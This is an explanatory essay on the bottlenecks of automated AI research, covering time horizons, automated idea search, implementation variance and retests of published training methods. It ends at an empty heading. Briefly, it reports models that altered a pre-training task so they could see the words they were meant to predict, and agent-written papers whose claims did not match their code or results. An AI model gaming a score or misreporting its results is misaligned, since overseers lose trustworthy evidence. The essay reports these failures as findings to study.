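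The usual measure is METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which a model has an even chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It is not the time the AI spends working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

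The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has complete instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, so someone who already knew the project would need less time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its even chance of success at that length was an average across tasks. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

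METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

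The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be between about 4 and 23 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

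Better models also speed up people who work with them. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot didn't test how much either model helps compared with no AI.

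### From a sentence to a score

The Stanford group behind the two studies of human and AI proposals then replaced the human executors with software. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a three-part automated executor.

1. The implementer gives a language model the idea and the existing code, and asks for ten versions of the necessary changes at once. If a set of changes doesn't fit the code, the model sees the error and gets up to two chances to revise it. The implementer passes on the first version that fits.
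2. The scheduler checks for new programs at regular intervals, works out what chips each needs and queues it.
3. The worker runs the experiment on those chips. If the run succeeds, it uploads the score and the full training log, which the model that proposed the idea can then read. If the code crashes, the worker stops.

Si and colleagues set two problems. The first, on pre-training, was a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model. They trained each model for 25 minutes and scored it by its loss, a measure of error on unseen text. The second was on post-training, the later phase that improves a model's behaviour on particular kinds of task. The executor had to improve GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. They scored the results by a small model's accuracy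 on mathematics problems.

Most of the ideas that Si and colleagues tested ran. They took 50 from each of three models and counted how many produced a valid score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out its own ideas, 84 per cent ran in post-training and 90 per cent in pre-training. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded 90 per cent in pre-training, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had a significantly lower rate than either Claude model. When GPT-5 carried out Sonnet's ideas, the rates fell to 42 and 78 per cent, so changing the executor halved the share of post-training ideas that got a score. A valid score shows only that the program ran, not that it did what the idea described.

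### Ten rounds of search

Si and colleagues then had the models use the scores in an evolutionary search. In the first round, a model proposed 50 ideas for post-training or 80 for pre-training. In the second, it made half the batch by combining ideas that had beaten the starting code, and the other half by proposing ideas that differed from a sample of those it had already tried. The share of combined ideas grew in later rounds. Over ten rounds, each of the three models proposed 500 ideas for post-training and 800 for pre-training.

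| | Starting code | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach the target | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human score of 68.8 per cent was the best by a student in a Stanford course that set the problem as homework. The human time of 2.1 minutes was the speedrun record in December 2025, after entrants had spent more than a year building on one another's work. The search therefore beat the best student's score, but its speedrun time was more than nine times the specialists' record.

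Sonnet found the winning post-training method by the second round. The method simplified GRPO by removing two standard parts, one that corrects for answers produced by a slightly older version of the model and one that caps the size of each update, and it used precisely tuned settings. Opus reached the best pre-training result in the ninth round by combining several changes to the network with tuned settings and an average of the model's recent versions.

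Si and colleagues had another language model sort the ideas into changes of settings and new methods, which needed new code.

| Problem and model | Ideas that only changed settings | Settings: average | Settings: best | New methods: average | New methods: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy, start 48.0%) | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 45.0% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 48.4% | 69.4% | 45.0% | 67.4% |
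| Opus 4.5 | 4% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 46.5% | 61.6% |
| Pre-training (loss, start 3.255, lower is better) | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 15% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

On average, new methods did worse than the starting code for every model on both problems, although a few disastrous runs may have strongly affected the pre-training averages. In most cases, though, the best result came from a new method. The labels are rough, since one idea could contain both kinds of change. Sonnet's proposal to adjust the difficulty of the practice problems scored 64.0 per cent, but Sonnet also proposed using "the proven hyper-parameters" from earlier rounds, so the score doesn't show how much the difficulty adjustment contributed.

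The search also directly tested whether more execution helps. Opus kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. Extra experiments still helped Opus, but another hundred would probably have added little for the other two models, so effective ideas were their scarce input. Over the first three rounds of pre-training, GPT-5 did significantly better when it could read earlier results than when it proposed the same number of ideas without them. Some of its good ideas therefore came from execution, as Li and Chen had argued from their histories of human projects.

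### Training for better ideas and getting safer ones

Besides search, which leaves the model unchanged, Si and colleagues tried to train the open-weight model Qwen3-30B to produce better ideas, using the executor's score as the reward. An idea whose code failed earned zero. Each round of pre-training experiments tested 128 ideas on 1,024 GPUs, and the 68 rounds used up to about 29,000 GPU-hours.

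The average reward rose, but the best idea in each round got no better. In post-training, average accuracy went from 25.3 to 34.3 per cent over 40 rounds, still below the untouched code's 48.0 per cent because failures counted as zeros. At the start of the pre-training run, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch were one of two simple changes: swapping one standard way of rescaling the network's internal signals for another, or averaging the model's recent versions. By the end, 119 were. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

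The reward explains much of why training favours dull ideas. Suppose a bold idea has a one in ten chance of running and reaches 70 per cent accuracy when it does, while a dull one always runs and reaches 49. If a failed run scores zero, the average reward is 7 for the bold idea and 49 for the dull one, so training pushes the model towards dull ideas. A researcher who can test 256 ideas at once should prefer bold ones, because only the best result matters and about 26 of them would reach 70 per cent.

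The reasoning the model wrote before each idea also became much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so the training rewarded shorter reasoning. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts. They saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped each trial early, so it is unclear whether a longer run would have helped.

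Thousands of GPU-hours failed to improve the best idea, so compute was not the limiting factor here. The model's ideas lacked variety, and an unreliable executor made this worse because ambitious ideas earned less reward when it failed to implement them. A more capable executor would presumably let more ambitious ideas earn a reward, but rewarding average performance would still favour safe ones.

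### One idea, many programs

All these experiments tested each idea with only one program. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much an idea's score depends on which program an agent happens to write. They had agents independently code the same description of an idea many times, then compared the scores. The full study covers 3,048 coding attempts on 31 tasks in which a model assigns rows of a table to categories.

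Their main experiment used 18 of those tasks and four ideas, such as stopping training early or removing uninformative columns. For each idea, coding agents wrote five programs for choosing between ideas and another twelve to estimate how good the idea was. One kind of agent was tightly limited in how often it could inspect and repair its work, and the other was freer. Among programs that an AI judge considered faithful to the idea, the standard deviation in accuracy was about one percentage point for both kinds of agent. Chance in training explains little of that variation, because most programs got identical scores when Ning and colleagues trained them three times with different random numbers.

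In a typical example, twelve programs that faithfully implemented the same idea scored between 86.25 and 87.5 per cent on a task with 160 test items, a difference of two items.

One point of variation between programs matters more when the improvement is small. If an idea adds half a point on average, and the programs that implement it vary around that in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a single program will show no gain 31 per cent of the time. Five programs will all show no gain only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the idea adds three points, a single program will show no gain about once in 700 attempts. One disappointing result is therefore strong evidence against a large improvement but weak evidence against a small one.

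A crash is even weaker evidence about an idea's quality. The same post-training ideas from Sonnet ran half as often when GPT-5 coded them. A program that times out may also be sound. In the study by Ning and colleagues, checking machine load recovered 29 of the 55 programs that had timed out on one task.

Success can also mislead, because a program that wins a contest is likely to be a lucky version of its idea. Ning and colleagues picked ideas by the average score of their five programs, kept the best program, and tested it on new data. It beat the starting model by 0.48 points for the limited agents and 0.80 for the freer ones. Fresh programs for the same ideas gained only 0.10 and 0.35. The difference came mostly from a few tasks, and on the median task it was about 0.03 points. A lab that reuses the winning code keeps the larger gain, but one that writes new code for the idea to suit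 a bigger model should expect the smaller gain.

Ning and colleagues tested whether it helps to code every idea several times before choosing among them. They found no significant difference between choosing by one program per idea and choosing by the average of five. The simple calculation in the table may explain why. It assumes two ideas whose programs vary by one point, as above, and gives the chance of picking the worse idea and the average accuracy lost as a result.

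| True gap between the ideas | One program each: wrong choice | Average loss | Five programs each: wrong choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 44% | 0.09 | 38% | 0.08 |
| 1 point | 24% | 0.24 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 3 points | 2% | 0.05 | Almost never | 0.00 |

Choosing the worse of two ideas is a common mistake when they are nearly equally good, but it then matters little. As the gap between them grows, mistakes matter more but become rarer. Coding each idea repeatedly therefore helps mainly when the gap is moderate. The experiment had only 18 tasks, many of them tied, so it could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

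Reliable implementation was therefore only slightly scarce, at least for ideas this simple. Consistent with this, Bansal and colleagues found that two models got nearly the same effect from 58 of 66 ideas. Vaguer ideas and larger programs leave the coder more choices, so results could vary far more between implementations.

### Choosing what to test with a fixed budget

Few teams have the resources to test every idea even once. In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) present a system for that situation, the Agentic Idea Manager. It sorts a growing pool of ideas into groups, ranks the groups and the ideas within them on the evidence so far, and decides which to test next. It deliberately reserves some tests for low-ranked ideas. After each test, an auditing step checks whether the program cheated or strayed from the idea. If the program implemented a different idea, the auditor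 rewrites the description to match, so that the score is recorded for the idea that was tested.

Choi and colleagues compared AIM with rival systems on ten tasks, giving every system the same underlying model and the same limits of 60 or 300 experiments and 6 to 24 hours. On five tasks in making programs faster, AIM averaged 67.0 per cent, against 65.4 for the best rival, ScientistOne. On five longer tasks, which covered model development and code for graphics chips, it averaged 55.8 against 50.9.

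These gains are modest, and about two-thirds of the second came from a single task, choosing training data to make a model better at following instructions. On that task, AIM scored 61.8 and ScientistOne 45.1, but AdaEvolve, which does not manage ideas and keeps modifying its best program so far, scored 82.7. Choi and colleagues suggest that success on this task depends on refining one recipe of filters and length limits, which suits AdaEvolve.

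The AIM paper tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time on the task of speeding up a language model's attention. The full system scored 90.5, compared with 85.9 without the grouping and ranking of ideas and 87.6 without the auditor. Selecting ideas was thus the scarcest input on this task, followed by trustworthy results.

Ranking was still far from reliable. In one round of the data task, AIM tested the idea it had ranked first of six in the leading group and another it had ranked fifth. The top-ranked idea scored 0.119 and the fifth scored 0.377, which tied the best result up to that point. Choi and colleagues chose this example to explain why the system keeps testing low-ranked ideas, so the example doesn't show how often the ranking fails.

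They also worked out how many ideas a team must test to find at least one good one if it can't tell beforehand which are good. With *K* ideas, *G* of them good, and *C* tested, the chance of missing every good idea is the number of ways to choose *C* ideas from the *K* − *G* bad ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *C* from all *K*. For the earlier team with 40 ideas, 2 of them good, 10 tests give a 44 per cent chance of finding a good one, 20 tests give 76 per cent, and 27 give 90 per cent. When the pool is large, the number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to *K*/*G*, so if good ideas are half as common, a team needs about twice as many tests.

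The formula favours trying many ideas once each. It assumes that one faithful program shows how good an idea is. Choi and colleagues admit that this assumption is idealised, and AdaEvolve's score on the data task shows how much repeated refinement can add. As a compromise, AIM lets each coding agent improve its program several times before the idea gets its final score.

### Faster chips and weak experiments

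The systems described so far started with a problem, working code and a score to improve. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave agents only a broad computer science topic, such as computer vision or operating systems, and short guidelines. Three commercial coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) chose their own questions, ran experiments and wrote 117 papers for about $9 each.

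An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for a typical human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Scores for all three agents fell when reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, much as the Stanford scores had fallen once people carried out the AI ideas. Zhang and colleagues then checked each paper by hand and concluded that none met the standard of a top conference. The average human-executed project in the Stanford study also fell short of that high standard.

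| Share of papers | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that don't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Too few or too small experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

To test whether better hardware would help, Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat eight topics on Nvidia H100 chips, which are much faster than the A6000 it had used before. Its average score from the reviewers who saw the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that the bottleneck was the agents' ability to design experiments rather than compute.

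The first half of that conclusion holds for Codex in this setting. Codex planned only about six experiments per paper and often described its work as a pilot study, so it may have had little use for faster chips. A researcher with a queue of large experiments would benefit much more from them. The repeat is also small, at 24 papers, and the paper reports one H100 in one place and eight in another.

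The second half rests on the manual checks, which found many badly designed experiments. But better design wouldn't prevent invented results, which are a failure of honesty. Zhang and colleagues also restricted their checks to integrity, because they considered novelty too subjective, and left AI reviewers to judge the ideas. Those reviewers rated experimental rigour lower than any other quality, including novelty. Still, people checking for false numbers and missing experiments were unlikely to notice a shortage of good ideas.

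### Four studies and their bottlenecks

Si and colleagues write that automated AI research is "bottlenecked by the ability of LLMs to generate effective ideas". Choi and colleagues hold that getting reliable evidence about an idea takes more resources than proposing it. Zhang and colleagues say the bottleneck is experiment design.

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the machines supplied | Scarcest input |
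|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Problem, code, score, many chips | Ideas and programs | Effective, varied ideas |
| Ning and colleagues | Ideas, data, score | Programs | Reliable implementation, slightly |
| Choi and colleagues | Problem, score, fixed budget | Ideas, choices, programs | Selection, then trustworthy results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Topic, guidelines, one chip | Everything else | Experiment design and honest reporting |

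Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies were set up, since each group found the bottleneck in something it had left to the machines. Si and colleagues chose the data, the time limit and the score themselves, so bad experimental design could hardly have held their system back. Choi and colleagues gave all the systems they compared the same model and budget, so the differences they measured had to come from how each system used them. The agents in the last study had to design their own experiments, and many did it badly.

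The studies also used different models. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and the newer models' rates of fabrication and poor planning may be very different. Even among the models Zhang and colleagues tested, the share of papers with claims that didn't match the evidence ranged from 5 to 77 per cent.

Si and colleagues have the best evidence for a shortage of ideas because they varied the number of experiments and checked whether results improved. But they also report that their executor failed to carry out many promising ideas, so part of the apparent shortage was due to poor execution.

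### From small tasks to frontier research

Some frontier work resembles these tasks. Faster code for attention saves computing power on every training run. A computer can check that the code's output is correct, and measuring its speed takes a few seconds. A lab can test thousands of such ideas, and the gains should carry over well.

The results for training methods are less certain. Si and colleagues' winning post-training method beat GRPO with one small model, one set of problems and a short time limit. It removed parts meant to keep training stable, which a longer run might need. Si and colleagues did not test whether any of their winners worked on larger models or other data. They also scored each idea by the highest accuracy the model reached on a fixed set of problems at any point in training, so the best of 500 ideas probably owes its score partly to luck, like the winning programs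 in *The Implementation Lottery*.

Using a fixed score also encourages cheating. While Si and colleagues were developing the pre-training problem, models several times changed the network so that it had access to the words it was meant to predict. The group blocked this by making the final test reveal one word at a time. They could do this because they knew what a valid result looked like, which is harder to specify for a question such as whether a model has become more honest.

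AI does much worse on tasks that have no automatic score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a common job in AI research. Its staff judged the designs and found none useful, as Newsroom America reported. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Time horizons are also much shorter on real research tasks than on benchmarks, as the success rates of OpenAI's agents on tasks of a few hours suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark figures were converted from a general index of ability rather than measured by METR, so the conversion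 may explain part of the gap. Company staff also give models tasks that require knowledge of the project, and METR deliberately excludes such tasks.

The time each test takes limits the method even where a good score exists. A search of 800 ideas is practical when each takes 25 minutes to test. If each needed a week on a large cluster and a lab could run ten at a time, the same search would take a year and a half. The lab would have to discard most of the ideas untested or judge them from smaller runs, and both depend on knowing which small results will hold at larger scale.

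## What happened to published ideas when they were retested or scaled up

Published papers contain many ideas that already have one encouraging result, usually from a small model. Several groups have each retested a batch of these ideas under equal conditions and counted how many still helped. These counts are the nearest thing to a public hit rate for machine learning ideas.

### Fifty-one variants of the transformer

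By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but most widely used models still followed the 2017 design closely. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt the changes in one code base. They trained nearly all the variants with the same settings, and matched either their size or their computation to an ordinary transformer with 223 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). They compared the models' errors on unseen text and their scores on three language tasks and translation.

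Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 ended the main training with a lower error than the ordinary transformer, but only six beat it on all five measures. Those six contain three ideas. Three variants use gated units, in which one part of a layer controls how much of another part's signal gets through. One uses a simpler way to keep the network's internal signals at a steady size. The other two divide part of the network into "experts" and use only one or a few of them for each word.

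Of the three ideas, gated units and the simpler rescaling are now standard in open models, and many of the largest models use the third, mixture of experts. A fair test on a small model therefore identified changes that still matter years later, although the study may have helped them spread.

Narang and colleagues also checked whether they had tested the failed techniques fairly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied approved it. They tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had performed poorly, but none matched the ordinary Transformer. However, changes that came from their own code base did suspiciously well. Implementations of the same idea can differ in quality, so some of the failures were probably good ideas that depended on details missing from the versions they tested.

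Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, retested 19 other changes in models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varies by chance. Six changes raised the score by more than twice that variation, and six lowered it by more than twice that variation. With 19 comparisons, some changes will pass by luck, and only two improvements remained after a strict correction for this. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

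On the strictest count, then, one change in 19 survived. But in the same study, Zhao and colleagues also trained seven promising changes to completion at 3 billion parameters, including some whose earlier gains could have been chance. All seven beat the unmodified model, by an average of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 at the smaller size. They trained the unmodified model only once at 3 billion, so a bad run could have made all seven look better than they were, but only an unusually bad run would explain the result. Small improvements may therefore be more common than the strictest count suggests. They are also hard to rank in advance, since the best of the seven at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth at 3 billion.

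The study also shows that error on unseen text, though easy to measure, can understate how much a change hurts a model's performance. One change, which replaces a standard step in attention, raised this error by only 2.4 per cent but cut benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

### Optimisers that were twice as fast

AdamW has been the usual optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model as it learns) for language models, and many papers have proposed faster alternatives. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser's settings separately.

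| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 times | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2 times | Under 1.2 times on average for optimisers of its type |
| Soap | 1.4 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times for small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| Muon | 2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times for small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |

The claims were inflated mainly because papers had not tuned AdamW carefully. Several had copied its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from the published recipe for GPT-3. Tuning the learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, so a new optimiser could appear twice as fast as AdamW when it only matched a tuned version.

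Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted from the shrinking gains that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That now looks too pessimistic. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters if its settings changed with model size by the right rule, but that the advantage quickly vanished otherwise. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the sequel to the original comparison, added an idea called Hyperball, which raised Muon's gain at 1.2 billion parameters from about 10 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent. Muon with Hyperball also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though with settings the researchers chose by hand.

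Muon's remaining weakness is its speed. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), it won all 20 comparisons on equal amounts of data, but AdamW did better on language when training time was equal, because Muon's code took up more than half of its training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found much the same trade-off in image models of up to 15 billion parameters. Better code could make Muon faster.

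Muon was probably a good idea all along, but showing this took a scaling rule, another idea and a lot of careful tuning. Retests can therefore miss good ideas as well as expose bad ones. A lab that had trusted the 2025 prediction would have dropped Muon.

LoRA adapts a finished model by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers have published many supposed improvements to it. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), one variant scored 64 per cent on school mathematics problems and plain LoRA scored 53, but at a learning rate far too low for plain LoRA. When each method used its best learning rate, plain LoRA beat most of the variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods and got nearly the same result.

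In the two transformer studies, 6 of 51 and 2 of 19 changes clearly helped, or roughly one in ten. Labs' private hit rates could be lower, because published ideas have already passed their inventors' own tests. They could also be higher, because labs know their own code and may keep their best ideas secret. If one in ten is about right, the team with forty ideas has four good ones instead of two, and testing ten ideas at random will find one of them on average.

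### Where the efficiency gains came from

A hit rate counts all good ideas equally, though some matter more than others. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed hundreds of published models, and its estimates imply that training a model to the same performance took about 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reconstruct that figure from the gains due to individual ideas.

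Researchers removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most removals increased the computation needed by less than a factor of 1.5. The gains from the components also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from older networks to transformers, gave a predicted improvement of 21.7-fold, but the actual combination gave 7.9-fold.

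Next they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network for text, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Removing the post-2017 improvements from the transformer increased the computation it needed by about the same factor at every size.

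Extending these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. The second row is the switch to the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which a lab with more compute should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Labs following the earlier rule made their models too large for the amount of text.

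The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small ideas that nobody measured could explain the shortfall. Even if small ideas explained all of it, the two large changes would still account for 72 per cent of the total. The extrapolation is a more serious worry, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a quarter of the smallest GPT-2. Nobody has spent years learning to scale LSTMs, so their true disadvantage may also be smaller. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25 per cent in each direction, and the two changes still accounted for most of the total.

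At small scale, better data may have contributed more to progress than better model recipes. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and the researcher J. Han trained models that combined public model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that automated researchers could find many such data improvements by training on different text and seeing what works. Candidate ideas for these improvements are easy to generate, and finding the good ones depends mostly on running experiments.

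Patel and Han warned against concluding that model ideas hardly matter. They thought the main value of these ideas was to stop training from breaking down as models grew, which a comparison of small models can't show. The same caution applies to *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 models and found that training compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier. This suggests that leading companies don't owe their position mainly to secret ideas, but they may still have needed ideas that everyone shares to use so much compute.

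### Ten good ideas, one of them large

The value of ideas has a heavy-tailed distribution when a few are worth more than all the others together. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate ideas improve training efficiency, nine by a factor of 1.1 each and one by a factor of 10. The nine smaller improvements combined make training only 2.4 times as efficient, and the large one accounts for 73 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

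A team that tests ten of these ideas at random has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one good idea, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding the large one. Its members could reasonably say that good ideas are abundant and still miss most of the value. A claim that good ideas are abundant should therefore specify a minimum size.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that most of the records it examined for the nanoGPT speedrun's medium-sized model beat the previous record by only a modest factor. Over several years, such gains add up to about 1.6 times the efficiency per year. None of the changes clearly becomes more valuable with scale, as the transformer did, and the contest's founder has said that some are unlikely to work in larger models.

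Execution still matters when the tail is heavy. In the example, doubling the number of tests to 20 doubles the chance of finding the large idea, but only if the tests are large enough to reveal it. The Chinchilla rule and the one it replaced gave nearly the same efficiency at the sizes the earlier researchers had tried, and differed noticeably only in bigger models. Even many small experiments would have shown little reason to switch. Compute therefore limits researchers' ability to discover ideas like this as well as to use them.

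### Mixture of experts, from 1991 to 2017 and after

Many people who think execution is the bottleneck point out that today's methods rest on old ideas. The sparse experts that did well in the 2021 retest are a good example. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks, or "experts", and a "gate" that decided how much weight each one got. They wanted each expert to specialise, and they tested the method on distinguishing vowels. Every expert still ran on every example, so the method saved no computation.

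Most experts stay idle at any one time, and this is the feature that matters today. Researchers began to pursue this idea seriously in the early 2010s, and in 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made it work at scale in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters but used only a small fraction of them for each word.

Scaling up the mixture of experts took more ideas. The gate kept sending inputs to the same few experts, so Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to its choices and a penalty for uneven use. The engineering was also hard, because the experts had to sit on different chips and exchange data quickly. A model that large needed a matching amount of text, and they trained on up to 100 billion words, but nobody had the chips or that much text in 1991.

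Researchers then had to adapt the method from LSTMs to transformers, and later designs simplified the gate. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each word. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that using experts improves efficiency by about a factor of two. That is a large gain for one idea, but it took about a quarter of a century to achieve.

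### Diffusion models, from 2015 to 2020

A diffusion model is trained on images to which a program has added noise in many small steps. The network learns to reverse those steps, so it can then start from pure noise and produce a new image. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in 2015, but its images were not good enough to attract many followers. Most image-generation researchers preferred adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

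In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel produced excellent images in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They trained a network to predict the noise in an image and simplified its training objective, drawing on related work that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had published in 2019. When they compared two networks that both predicted noise, the simplified objective alone cut the distance between generated and real images, on a standard measure, from 13.5 to 3.2. They also used a better network design, which combined a 2015 layout for medical images with attention.

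Neither data nor compute was the obstacle. Both papers used CIFAR-10, a 2009 collection of small images. Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in 10.6 hours on eight cores of Google's AI chips. Judging by peak speeds, eight high-end GPUs from 2015 could have trained it in about four days.

For five years, diffusion models lacked a few further ideas and people willing to look for them. More programmers might have helped, because experiments on such small images took little compute and someone could have found the better objective by trial and error. But labs already had programmers and assigned them to adversarial networks, so the delay looks more like a failure to choose the right idea than a shortage of labour.

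### Reinforcement learning for reasoning, up to 2025

Rewarding a model for right answers is an even older idea. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) links GRPO, the method that Si and colleagues' automated search later simplified, to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. It works better if the program first subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected reward, so that only outputs that beat the baseline become more likely. PPO, a more stable method from 2017, usually trains a second network to estimate that baseline. GRPO, which DeepSeek published in 2024, instead uses the average reward of its group of answers, so it doesn't need the second network.

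OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which it trained using GRPO. The choice of algorithm may have mattered little. In a small test on arithmetic puzzles, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports scores of 0.575 for GRPO and 0.567 for PPO.

The starting model mattered more. If all the answers to a question are wrong, their scores all equal the group's average and the model learns nothing. With eight answers per question, a model that is right 0.1 per cent of the time gets at least one correct answer on 0.8 per cent of questions, compared with 57 per cent for a model that is right 10 per cent of the time. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the recent breakthroughs in reinforcement learning happened partly because language models had become good enough to earn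 some reward.

Experiments with small models trained from scratch support this. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), GRPO helped on unfamiliar problems only when they resembled the model's pre-training data. The paper also cites evidence that some models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are spurious, which makes sense if the training mostly brings out an ability the model already has.

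That ability came from years of pre-training on huge amounts of text, which depended on the transformer. Researchers also had to collect problems with checkable answers, build systems that could generate and mark long answers in bulk, and discover that models answer better when they write out their steps. Some of these pieces were in place by 2021, when serious work began at OpenAI, and execution explains more of the remaining three-year delay than of the three decades before it.

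### What the age of an idea shows

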